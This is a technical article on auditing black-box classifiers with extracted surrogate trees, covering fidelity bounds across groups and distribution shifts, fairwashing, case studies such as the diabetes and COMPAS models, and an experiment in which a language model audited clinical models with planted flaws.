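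Comparing a tree with a forest is much harder. Vidal and Schiffer proved in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* that this problem is NP-hard, even with full access to the forest. To see why, suppose 50 trees each approve any applicant who meets at least one of three conditions, with different conditions for different trees, and another 49 trees refuse everyone. The forest decides by majority, so it approves only applicants whom all 50 trees approve. It is equivalent to a single leaf labelled "refuse" exactly when no such applicant could exist. If the conditions may include negatives such as "has no mortgage", checking whether one could exist is the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

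TRA still faces this difficulty, because the forest owner's software has to solve a problem of this kind whenever it reports that no counterfactual exists in a region. 148 queries may therefore require a great deal of computing, though in practice the amount is often manageable. Vidal and Ferry cite experiments in which leading solvers for one broad class of such problems became a thousand to a million times faster between the early 2000s and today, partly because of better hardware.

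An exact copy of a forest can also be very large. According to *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023), the smallest equivalent tree may be as deep as the depths of all the forest's trees added together, so a forest of 100 trees of depth 4 could need a tree of depth 400. Many of that tree's regions contribute little to classifying actual samples.

### What carries over to neural networks

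TRA relies on each boundary being a threshold on a single feature, but a neural network's boundaries can slant in any direction. TRA would never finish on the lender that adds income and age, because however small the remaining regions get, the slanted boundary still crosses some of them, and those regions contain both answers.

Precise scores are useful for other kinds of model, though. Tramèr and colleagues recovered logistic regression models, which turn a weighted sum of the features into a probability. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, and each returned probability gives one linear equation, so d + 1 queries are enough. A neural network gives equations too, but solving them means fitting a new network, whose weights may be close to the original's without being equivalent. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that matched it on 99.96% of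 test data. When they used only the labels from a set of similar networks, an average of 108,200 queries per network gave about 99.2% agreement.

Gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to each feature, contain more information than scores. Oksuz and colleagues describe a proof that gradient queries can recover a network with a single hidden layer of h ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The number of queries grows in proportion to h log h, and the proof relies on an independence assumption about the network. For the larger networks in their survey, the results are only approximate. On handwritten digits, a copy of a convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while reaching it with label queries took 1,000. This is accuracy on the true labels, so the copy and the original could still assign different labels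 to many inputs.

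## What can an auditor conclude from a high fidelity score?

Most extracted trees are inexact copies. Suppose an auditor's tree agrees with the lender's classifier on 95% of fresh inputs from P, and approves older and younger applicants at the same rate. If older applicants make up 10% of the inputs, the classifier could still have a demographic parity gap between the two groups as large as 50 percentage points.

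To see why, write d_old and d_young for the share of each group on which the tree and the classifier disagree. Within a group, their approval rates can differ only because of those inputs, so they differ by at most the group's disagreement rate. In the worst case, the errors in the two rates add up:

$$\big|\text{gap}(\hat T)-\text{gap}(f)\big|\;\le\;d_{\text{old}}+d_{\text{young}}$$

If 10% of applicants are older and the rest are younger, a fidelity score of 95% fixes only the weighted average of the tree's disagreement rates with the classifier, 0.1 · d_old + 0.9 · d_young = 0.05. The tree could therefore have d_young = 0 and d_old = 0.5. For example, suppose the classifier approves 80% of younger applicants and 30% of older ones. A tree that matches it on every younger applicant, but also approves another 50% of older applicants whom the classifier rejects, has 95% fidelity and shows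 an 80% approval rate for both groups.

If the two groups are equally large, 95% fidelity limits the tree's error on either group to 10 points. If one group makes up only 5% of the inputs, the tree could disagree with the classifier on every member of it. To guarantee an error of at most 5 points on a group that makes up 10% of the inputs, the auditor would need an overall fidelity of 99.5%.

### Fidelity group by group

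An auditor can get a much better guarantee by drawing 1,000 test inputs from each group and measuring fidelity in each group separately. If she drew 1,000 inputs at random instead, only about 100 would be older applicants. If the tree agreed with the classifier on 95 of those, its fidelity for the group could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved an exact version of the bound in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. A group's net error is the share of its inputs that the tree approves but the classifier refuses, minus the share that the tree refuses but the classifier approves. The tree's gap in approval rates differs from the classifier's by exactly the difference between the two groups' net errors. The two kinds of disagreement offset each other within a group, so the error in the tree's gap is often well below the sum of the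 groups' disagreement rates.

They also fitted sparse decision trees to neural networks on four datasets and compared the trees' fidelity across groups. All figures in the table are percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| Prediction | Groups | Worst group's fidelity below average | Mean difference in fidelity between groups | Mean difference in signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 2, by sex | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
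| Passing the bar exam | 5, by race | 11.5 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Death in intensive care | 2, by sex | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Reoffending | 2, by race | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

On the income data, the tree copied the network noticeably better for one sex, but most of the errors cancelled and the tree's gap between the sexes was off by only half a point. The opposite happened when the black box was a logistic regression that predicted reoffending: the tree's fidelity differed by only 0.1 points between the two racial groups, but the signed errors differed by 1.2 points. Equal fidelity therefore does not prove that the tree has the right gap, so an auditor should report the signed errors as well.

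Balagopalan and colleagues tried training the trees on equal numbers of people from each group, but this didn't help on most datasets. The group with the worst fidelity wasn't always the smallest, so the auditor can't tell from group size where the errors are.

The same reasoning applies to any other claim she makes. For a claim about applicants who would have repaid their loans, she needs the tree's fidelity on those applicants, and for a claim about one leaf, she needs its fidelity within that leaf.

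Rare labels can also make overall fidelity misleading. *DeforestVis* (2023), which presents a tool for inspecting surrogates made of one-split trees, warns that accuracy-style fidelity can be inadequate when the data are imbalanced or some errors are more serious than others. If a classifier flags 2% of applications as fraud, a single leaf that always predicts "not fraud" has 98% fidelity but is useless. An auditor would notice this by measuring fidelity only on the flagged applications, where it is zero.

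### When applicants differ from the queries

Fidelity also depends on P. Let D be the distribution of real applicants. The total variation distance between P and D, written TV(P, D), is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. The inputs on which the tree and the classifier disagree are one such set, so

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat T(x)\ne f(x)\big]\;\le\;\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[\hat T(x)\ne f(x)\big]+TV(P,D)$$

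Suppose the lender has started lending to students, who now make up 20% of applicants, and P never generates anyone like them. If nothing else has changed, the distance is 0.2. For a tree with 95% fidelity under P, this gives an upper bound of 25% on the share of real applicants for whom the tree and the classifier disagree. The true worst case is 24%, which occurs when they disagree on every student and about 5% of everyone else.

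A shift within the range that P covers does less harm. For instance, incomes might be at most 0.6 for 60% of the auditor's queries but 80% of real applicants. If the distributions otherwise match, the distance is again 0.2. But no kind of input is more than 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 times as common among applicants as among her queries, so disagreement in use is at most 5% × 1.33 = 6.7%. This is a good reason to choose a P that generates every kind of applicant at least occasionally.

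Eshbaugh measured how fidelity changes outside the range of the training data. He trained a neural network on California housing data from the middle 80% of the income distribution and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate explained about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions within that range and about as much for the highest-income tenth, but only 29% for the lowest-income tenth. An auditor could not have told from the original score at which end fidelity would drop.

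Shifts can also affect fidelity more for some groups than for others. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) reports simulations with LIME, which fits a small linear surrogate around one input at a time. The fidelity gap between groups was much larger when the disadvantaged group's data shifted between training and testing than when the groups differed only in sample size.

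Even a perfect copy gives the wrong fairness gap if the auditor evaluates it on the wrong people. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on California census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its real demographic parity gap between the sexes was 0.01. They then simulated an auditor who had only another state's data, and the estimated gap was wrong by 0.13 on average. With data from any of six states, including Utah and Wyoming, the auditor would have wrongly judged the model unfair under a common rule that tolerates gaps of up to 0.2.

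They also proved that a distance of α between the two distributions can change the gap by α. The change can be even larger. For example, a group might make up 10% of P, with the classifier approving everyone in it. If half of that group is replaced in D by people the classifier refuses, the distance is only 0.05 but the gap changes by 0.5. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the owner release a privacy-protected dataset of real cases with the model's answers, though the auditor must then trust the owner's data.

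### Equally faithful trees with different features

Auditors often read a tree to learn which features the classifier uses. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) states the usual assumption that features appearing high and often in a surrogate tree are important in the model. The assumption held in a simulation with four relevant features and eight noise features, but it can fail badly when features are correlated.

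Suppose the lender approves everyone whose neighbourhood has a score above 0.5 and ignores income. In the auditor's records, the people in those neighbourhoods are exactly the people with incomes above 0.5. A tree that tests only income and a tree that tests only neighbourhood then both have perfect fidelity. The two splits have the same Gini gain, so the choice between them is arbitrary. If the auditor gets the income tree, she may wrongly conclude that the lender ignores neighbourhood, which can be a close stand-in for race. Rebuilding the tree from fresh queries may not expose the mistake, because software that breaks ties by column order will choose income every time.

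*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) uses an example of this form to show that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can lose that fidelity when the distribution of inputs changes. If the lender expands to a city where income and neighbourhood are independent and half of the applicants are above each threshold, the income tree agrees with the classifier only 50% of the time.

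Even if the correlation is imperfect and the two features fall on the same side of their thresholds for only 97% of applicants, the income tree still has 97% fidelity. Greedy splitting would now choose the neighbourhood, but only if P reproduces the other 3%. TREPAN draws each feature independently, which helps here because it removes the correlation completely, though it also generates some impossible applicants.

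Real data contain many such substitutes. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many similarly accurate models that work differently, and *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that two such models may explain the same prediction in different ways. In *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026), two rules were learned from different parts of a heart disease dataset. At least 90% of the patients who met either rule met both, yet only one of the rules used resting blood pressure. These rules predicted disease rather than another model's output, but a surrogate learner must also choose between substitutes.

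Lakkaraju and colleagues propose fitting the surrogate so that it stays accurate when a few features change. Suppose the model returns numbers and the surrogate's error averages at most ε even under the worst small change to each input. If one feature then changes by a small amount, the change in the surrogate's output differs from the change in the model's by at most 2ε on average, because the surrogate's average error is at most ε both before and after. Ordinary fidelity doesn't guarantee this. In their experiments on health, criminal justice and education data, the added robustness didn't reduce fidelity on the original distribution.

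*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that no explanation produced after training can certify procedural fairness, meaning that a model applies the same criteria to every group. Two loan applicants might get the same decision for different reasons. The claim about certification seems right, because a surrogate can match every decision and still get the reasons wrong. But an auditor with query access can also compare the model's decisions on pairs of applicants who differ only in neighbourhood.

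### Criticism of fidelity as a standard

Researchers don't agree on how to evaluate explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications and sorted their measures into 41 groups, of which fidelity is only one part.

One criticism is that auditors can confuse fidelity with accuracy. In another of Eshbaugh's experiments, a linear surrogate explained 92% of the variation in a neural network's predictions of medical insurance costs, but only 67% of the variation in the actual costs. The network itself explained 87% of the variation in actual costs, and a linear model trained directly on those costs explained 78%. An auditor who judged the network by its surrogate's 67% would have ranked it below the linear model, which it actually outperformed. Tree surrogates may give different figures, but auditors can make the same mistake with them just as easily.

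Another criticism is that two models can give the same answers even when those answers depend on different things. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on answers and agreement on what they depend on separately for eleven language models from four families, to find out when an open model can stand in for a closed one. Each model answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the researchers recorded the log-odds of its answers. They defined prediction fidelity as the squared correlation between two models' log-odds. For attribution fidelity, they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and correlated the resulting changes in the two models' log-odds.

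Median fidelity over all pairs of models was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered attribution fidelity to 0.17. Measurement noise doesn't explain the low values, since repeated runs of the sentence test gave a correlation of at least 0.91. Across seven test settings, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons.

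But much of the prediction fidelity came from both models answering correctly. Median fidelity was 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions on questions whose correct answer was "true", and 0.41 and 0.43 on those whose answer was "false". When both models were right, attribution fidelity was clearly higher. The study therefore shows that a pooled score can be high because most of the cases are easy, but not that models generally agree more on answers than on reasons. Unlike a surrogate, the models weren't trained to imitate each other. The study also left out the GPT-5 and Claude families because they don't return the probabilities it needed.

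An average hides differences between cases here too. The open model Qwen 2.5-14B correctly identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o in 82% of the prompts where a single sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer. It did so in 47% of the other two-thirds of prompts.

Oksuz and colleagues, who study attacks that steal models, recommend measuring fidelity on uniformly drawn inputs as well as on the usual test data. They also recommend reporting a curve of fidelity against the number of queries, and the variation across records instead of a single average. An auditor could do all of this. A curve that is still rising suggests that more queries would improve the tree, while one that levels off at 90% suggests that she needs a larger tree.

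### Testing the claim with fresh queries

A surrogate chosen by the classifier's owner can match the classifier closely yet look much fairer, as Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021). The auditor should therefore build the surrogate herself and test whatever it shows with fresh queries to the classifier. The table gives rough numbers for 95% confidence.

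| Claim read from the tree | Fresh queries | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier refuses nearly everyone in a certain leaf | 300 inputs that reach the leaf | no approvals, so at most 1% are exceptions |
| The neighbourhood hardly matters | 300 pairs that differ only in neighbourhood | no changed answers, so such a change matters for at most 1% of applicants |
| Two groups have nearly equal approval rates | 4,800 inputs from each group | a measured gap close to zero, accurate to within 2 points |

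If an auditor tests all 16 leaves of a tree, some results may be misleading by chance. To be 95% confident in all 16 results together, she needs about 570 inputs per leaf instead of 300.

The auditor doesn't need a tree to estimate the approval gap. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies ways to estimate the gap from limited queries, and its reference value for each classifier is the gap measured on 10,000 separate inputs. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) criticises audits that first reconstruct the model and then calculate fairness from the copy, because they are inefficient and may reveal a model that the owner wants to keep confidential.

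*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) found that its surrogate for a hate-speech classifier gave a reliable estimate of the disparity between groups only after about 500 to 750 queries, so it didn't use the surrogate to guide its audit. It measured disparity as a difference in ranking accuracy, which isn't directly comparable with an approval gap. Still, with 750 direct queries split evenly between two groups, an auditor could measure an approval gap to within about 7 percentage points without a surrogate.

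If the auditor already has a tree, she can use it to save queries. She calculates the tree's gap between the groups on a million inputs on her own computer, then queries the classifier only to estimate the tree's average signed error in each group, and corrects the gap by the difference. With 95% fidelity in both groups, estimating the gap to within 2 points takes about 1,900 queries, compared with 9,600 without the tree, because the errors vary much less than the classifier's answers. A poor tree would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it. Extracting a 31-node tree can take 15,000 queries or more, so it makes no sense to build one just for this.

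A surrogate tree is worth extracting when the auditor doesn't know what to ask. An auditor wouldn't think to check whether a diabetes model treats nail fungus as a sign of low risk until she saw that branch in a tree. She can then query the model about 300 new patients who fit the branch, but a test of this size would not find a rule that affects one patient in a million.

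## How well do surrogate audits find faults?

To measure how often an audit finds faults, researchers need a model whose faults they already know. Few early studies had one. Most measured fidelity instead, although a surrogate can have high fidelity and still miss a fault that affects few people.

Bastani and colleagues compared their path sampling method with CART on a fixed set of records. Their trees had higher fidelity on all 12 problems they used besides the diabetes model and the cart with the pole. The table shows eight of these 12. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false positives, and squared error is the average squared difference between the tree's prediction and the model's.

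| Model copied | Measure | Path sampling | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology, random forest | F1 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology, neural network | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Breast cancer, random forest | F1 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Prostate cancer, random forest | F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Student grades, random forest | squared error | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Student grades, neural network | squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |
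| Mountain car, control program | agreement | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| Pendulum, control program | squared error | 0.56 | 1.66 |

Some of the margins are tiny. Even if a third of the 366 dermatology patients were held out for testing, one extra disagreement would change F1 by more than the 0.003 that separates the two methods on the forest. The consistency of the results is more convincing, because the 12 problems come from seven datasets and simulations, and if the methods were equally good, a given method would have only a 1 in 128 chance of winning on all seven.

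A surrogate tree can copy a model more closely than a CART tree does and still copy it poorly. For the neural network that predicts student grades, the better tree was typically off by about 2 points on a 20-point scale.

Fidelity also doesn't show which disagreements matter. In their workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues used two extracted trees to balance the pole in place of the original program, which had earned a reward of 200. The trees agreed with the program on similar shares of test cases, 86.8% and 83.8%, but the first earned a reward of 190 and the second only 35.6.

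### The diabetes case

The best-known fault found using an extracted tree is in the diabetes model, where nail fungus and other unrelated diagnoses lowered the predicted risk, probably because they indicated a recent visit to a doctor.

Bastani and colleagues found support for this explanation in the data. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous doctor's visit had a higher risk of diabetes than those with exactly one, although one would expect people who visit a doctor to be sicker. A second tree, from a forest trained on another provider's patients, contained a similar branch that began with chest pain. The pattern was statistically significant in both the patient data and the original forest, so it was not an artifact of the tree.

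Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, abdominal pain had a correlation of −0.098 with high risk. This pattern would have been hard to find by checking one diagnosis at a time, because the correlation across all patients was almost zero (0.008).

The forest was a weak model, with an F1 of only 0.24 on the true outcomes. About 12% of the patients had diabetes, so calling everyone high-risk would score 0.21. Nobody knows how many other faults the forest had, so the case doesn't show what share of its faults a tree would reveal.

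The cart and pole offer a clearer standard, because physics determines what a good control program should do. The program's action shouldn't depend on the cart's position along the track, but the extracted tree tested that position. The tree also treated left and right differently. Bastani and colleagues traced both faults to the training simulation, where the cart always started from a similar position and the pole usually fell to the left first. The program might therefore fail from a different starting position.

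### What the 46 students were asked

In the user study, each of the 46 students answered five questions about the diabetes model and skipped any they couldn't work out in a minute or two. Averaged over all the questions, they did better with the tree than with the rule list, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). A second part of the study, about the cart and pole, compared a 15-node tree with a decision set (an unordered collection of rules), and the difference wasn't significant.

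A reader can understand a surrogate perfectly and still be wrong about the model it approximates. Bastani and colleagues therefore checked whether the answers that were correct for each surrogate were also correct for the forest. They could check four of the five diabetes questions. The tree's answers were correct for the forest on all four, and the rule list's were correct on three.

For two of the three questions about the cart and pole, students had to judge whether the surrogate had a desirable symmetry, such as choosing its action independently of the cart's position. They knew which property to check, so the study is weak evidence of how many faults they would have noticed unprompted. The breast cancer experiment in the workshop paper comes closer to a real test, because the researchers themselves had left in the invalid feature that appeared in all ten trees. But the fault was easy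 to expose, since the time until a cancer returns largely determines whether it returns within 24 months.

In the same paper, Bastani and colleagues used extracted trees to investigate why some neural networks did badly at identifying the origin of wines. Five of the networks had an F1 of at least 0.955, and the rest were at or below 0.741. A test on chlorides appeared in the top three layers almost exclusively in trees from the poor networks. This gave them a feature to investigate, but didn't explain why those networks had come to rely on chlorides.

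### Comparing a score with what happened

Some auditors can't send queries and have only a file of past cases, with each person's score and what happened afterwards. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this situation. It fits one readable model to the scores and another to the outcomes, using the same people and features. If the two models treat a feature differently, the score may be giving it too much or too little weight.

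Both models are additive, meaning each feature has its own curve and the prediction is the sum of the curves' values (some versions also include pairs of features). The auditor can then subtract one model's curve for age from the other's and check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. Tan and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious how to compare two decision trees this way.

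The first tests of the method used two scores whose inputs were known. The first score, a published formula for the chance that someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon, gives 3 points for a suspicious object and 1 point each for two other circumstances. From 126,457 stops with 40 features, the surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The second was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The data had 16 features, of which the police said they used only eight, and the surrogate relied on those same eight. Race and sex were among the other eight.

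The New York formula was an easy target because it is itself additive. COMPAS, the proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, was much harder. Tan and colleagues found that the score and the outcomes agreed closely on the effect of previous offences but differed on other features:

- The score assigned African Americans more risk, and white defendants less, than the outcomes justified.
- It overstated the risk for women and understated it for men.
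- It gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, although their actual risk appeared to be the highest.

These differences may arise because the recorded outcomes reflect discrimination, because only 3% of the people in the data were aged 18 to 20, or because the data lack something that COMPAS uses.

Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing inputs. Suppose a score uses employment, employment also predicts reoffending, and the auditor's data doesn't include it. Her model of the score and her model of the outcomes will then tend to make their larger errors on the same people, so the errors will be positively correlated. For COMPAS, the 95% interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the New York and Chicago scores and one from the lender Lending Club, the correlation was at or very near zero.

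A correlation of 0.1 is small, but other evidence also suggests that an input was missing. Even a random forest typically missed the COMPAS score by about 2 points on its 10-point scale. Adding data on 3,000 more people reduced the additive surrogate's error only from 2.00 to 1.98. The possible missing input weakens the finding about race, because if it is correlated with race, it could account for part of the difference.

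The test can detect only inputs that affect both the score and the outcome. If a lender's scores depended on which branch took the application, and the branch was unrelated to repayment, the two sets of errors would be uncorrelated.

### 24 planted flaws

Zhiyu Liu and Xinyu Yang published a much stricter test in November 2026, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models on data from the International Stroke Trial. Each uses 25 inputs to predict either whether a stroke patient will be dead after six months or whether the patient will be dead or dependent on others. They made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy, giving 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones.

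The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a large language model made by OpenAI. It could write code that sent any inputs to a model and read the predicted log-odds, but it had no access to the model's weights or the patients' records. It audited every model three times without being told which ones had a planted flaw. Liu and Yang set the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them.

| Planted flaw | Change to the model | Runs in which GPT-6 Astra found it | Models in which a script found it |
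|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup predicted too low | log-odds lowered by 1 for 6% to 13% of patients | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Risk factor reversed | for example, older age lowers the predicted risk | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step | log-odds jump up or down by 1 at an arbitrary cut-off | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

A drop of 1 in log-odds turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%, so these were large flaws. GPT-6 Astra found them in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always had the same result, so the study provides 24 independent results. Of these, 23 were successes, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the success rate. GPT-6 Astra missed only the smallest reversal, which was of a visuospatial disorder that had raised the log-odds by 0.29. The other reversed effects ranged from 0.44 to 1.75.

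Some of the flaws the audit found would hardly have affected a fidelity score. One reversal, concerning unconscious patients, changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, so a surrogate that missed it completely could still agree with the model's yes-or-no answers for about 99% of patients.

GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate for each model, using an additive formula rather than a tree. Each formula was made up of a starting value, linear terms, terms that apply only above a threshold, and products of two inputs. On average, these formulas explained 97.6% of the variation (R²) in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for a formula that an analyst fitted. GPT-6 Astra's formulas were least accurate for the neural networks, at 94.1%.

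The extra fidelity came with longer formulas. They had a median of 128 terms, while the analyst's had 42 and a 31-node tree has only 15 tests. It's also unclear how much the formulas helped to find the flaws, because GPT-6 Astra reported both in the same reply and could have found the flaws with separate queries.

The script in the last column of the table used no language model and found all 24 flaws. It searched for subgroups with unusual predictions, checked the direction of each established risk factor, and looked for the largest step in each continuous input. Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which three kinds of flaw they had planted, and they gave it a list of the risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, but its instructions described the same three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show how well the model would find a kind it hadn't been told about. A script seems the better choice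 for kinds of flaw that the auditor can name in advance.

### How many of the reported problems were real?

GPT-6 Astra reported far more problems than Liu and Yang had planted. A program could check 1,089 of the reports against the models, and 60% of those failed. For most of them, the check required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail, so they examined what the failed reports described.

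| Result | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 434 | 40% |
| In the model, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

The 60% of reports that failed are the last three rows together, so most of them described something real. If GPT-6 Astra reported a jump of 0.15 at age 72 and the model had exactly that jump, the report still failed because 0.15 is below the threshold of 0.25. The 60% figure is more useful to an auditor who wants to know how many reports are too minor to act on. The 15% figure is closer to the rate at which GPT-6 Astra reported things that weren't there, though some of those reports may be true of the one type of patient it had tried. The 15% figure is also less certain, because Liu and Yang chose the categories after seeing the results.

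The share of reports that weren't found averaged 15%, but it varied widely by kind of report. It was 9% for steps, which made up most of the reports, and 33% for subgroups. Among the claims the program could check that a risk factor works in the wrong direction, it was 55%. An auditor should be especially careful to check these claims, because a reversed risk factor sounds more alarming than a small step.

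Runs on clean models produced more reports than runs on flawed ones, averaging 17.3 against 10.0. Many of these reports came from two kinds of model, boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, whose predictions always move in steps. In 68 of the 69 runs where GPT-6 Astra found a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those the first problem listed wasn't in the model. An auditor doesn't know in advance whether her model is clean, so she can't simply trust the first item, but she can test it with a few more queries.

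A correct report about the model may still be wrong about patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, but only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs.

The conditions were also more favourable than they may be in a real audit. All the models came from one public trial that GPT-6 Astra may have read about. The models returned precise log-odds, whereas many owners provide only a label. No owner was trying to mislead the auditor.

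### Classifiers that read text

A surrogate tree can only reveal faults that involve the features it's given. Loan applications already have features, such as income and age, but the auditor has to define them for emails or online comments. The obvious features, which record whether certain words occur, work badly for classifiers built on language models.

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on six yes-or-no tasks and copied each one with a rule that adds up 16 weighted yes-or-no features. One version of the rule used words in the text as features, and the other used variables read from the model's internal layers. The table shows fidelity in percent, with the score for always giving the model's more common answer as a baseline.

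| Task | Commoner answer | 16 words | 16 internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50.0 | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| Formality | 51.5 | 78.7 | 95.3 |
| Film reviews | 52.2 | 69.8 | 89.5 |
| Sarcasm | 54.8 | 66.3 | 75.0 |
| Sentiment | 56.2 | 62.3 | 84.3 |
| Toxicity | 57.2 | 61.0 | 90.5 |

Words are nearly enough to imitate a spam classifier, since a few terms identify most spam. For toxicity, using 16 words was barely better than the baseline. A small text model trained directly to copy the classifiers reached 92.8% on average, which suggests that they are especially hard to imitate only when the features must be ones a person can read.

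An auditor who can only send queries can't see the internal variables, and their names are easy to misread. Each is named after a word, but when a variable was active, that word was in the text only about 10% of the time on average. In one comment, the variable called "hate" responded to the words "dark" and "shameless".

Gao and colleagues also looked at 281 texts that the classifiers had mislabelled. The rules based on internal variables reproduced 66.2% of these mistakes, although they matched 88.8% of all answers. The word rules reproduced 50.9%, about as many as a coin toss would. An auditor looking for mistakes should therefore expect lower fidelity on them than on the classifier's answers overall.

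Explanations can also use concepts instead of words. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) does this for two models that screen prompts for harmful content. A language model generates reasons for and against each decision, and a second step removes any reason that the most influential words in the prompt don't support. The method then merges similar reasons into general rules. One screening model wrongly classified as harmful a prompt that asked how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking. The explanation listed cutting off heads as the reason for the decision and the cooking context as a reason against it. This suggests a fault that an auditor could test for with more prompts about cooking.

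The results were mixed. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts, the concept rules agreed with 84% of decisions by the first screening model, Granite Guardian, while the word rules agreed with 56%. For the second model, Llama Guard, the word rules did better on four of the datasets, including one where they agreed with 68% of decisions and the concept rules with 57%. The concept rules also rely on another black box, a language model that helps decide which concepts a text contains.

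Researchers have tried other features too. *Learning to Explain* (2025) compares each text with typical sentences, and *LAMP* (2025) builds local linear surrogates from the reasons the language model gives. Features are easier to choose when the language model makes predictions from a patient's age, blood pressure and other measurements. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) took its features from medical hypotheses, and its surrogates revealed biases and inaccuracies.

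Automatic selection can easily miss a rare feature, even if it causes a serious fault. Suppose a toxicity classifier flags half of all comments, including every comment that names a certain religion. If 1 comment in 200 names that religion, the name occurs in 1% of flagged comments and in none of the unflagged ones. Gao and colleagues rank features by the difference between these two percentages, so dozens of more common words would probably rank higher. A surrogate without the name could still agree with the classifier on at least 99.5% of comments. An auditor who suspects such a fault should send the classifier pairs of comments that differ only in the religion they name.

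## What if the answers depend on something the auditor cannot see?

A pair of test comments exposes a fault only if the auditor can write an input that triggers it. The classifier may behave differently in a small region of inputs that she could query but never does, and more queries would improve her chances of finding it. But more queries don't help if the classifier's answer depends on hidden context that none of her inputs can change.

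### A small region she could have queried

Take the lender that approves applicants when income and age add up to more than 1. Suppose it also refuses everyone with an income between 0.80 and 0.85 and an age between 0.70 and 0.72. A uniform random query lands in this region with probability ε = 0.001. The chance that m independent queries all miss it is (1 − ε)^m, which is 37% for 1,000 queries and 5% for 3,000.

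The tree can omit the region even when queries land in it. In a leaf that otherwise contains only approvals, the exception contributes a weighted impurity of just under 2ε, so isolating it completely gains at most 0.002 and takes four cuts, one for each side of the box. Greedy splitting chooses each cut by its immediate gain. If the leaf contains all incomes and ages above 0.5, the best first cut gains about 0.00001. One cut through a square with sides of 0.1 that the slanted boundary crosses from corner to corner gains 0.00125, about 100 times as much. A tree with 16 leaves therefore uses up its splits along the boundary long before it reaches the exception.

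The auditor might still notice the region if she looked at the answers themselves. The exception makes up 1 in 250 inputs in that leaf, so 1,000 queries there would return about four refusals among the approvals. The extracted tree doesn't show these refusals because it labels the whole leaf "approve". They also barely affect fidelity, since a tree that is right everywhere else still scores 99.9%.

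Theorem 3.4 still applies, since the exception is part of the classifier and has positive probability under P. But if this group makes up 20% of real applicants, the same tree is wrong about all of that 20%.

### A context that no query changes

We can write a classifier with hidden context as f(x, z), where x is the input the auditor sends and z is everything else that affects the answer. For a lender, z might include the applicant's account history or the time of day. For a chatbot with memory, it might include messages from earlier sessions. For any online service, it includes the version of the model in use.

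Suppose the lender approves new applicants with incomes above 0.6, whatever their age, but approves existing customers with such incomes only if their age is also above 0.5. The auditor invents her applicants, so none of them has an account. A tree with a single split on income matches every answer she receives, and it shows no gap between age groups. If half of the real applicants are existing customers, with incomes and ages spread uniformly as in her queries, the tree misclassifies 10% of applicants. The lender actually approves 40% of older applicants and 20% of younger ones.

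The convergence theorem holds here for f(x, new), the lender's rule for new applicants, but it doesn't bound the error for existing customers. Measuring fidelity on fresh queries doesn't reveal that error, because the applicants in those queries have no accounts either.

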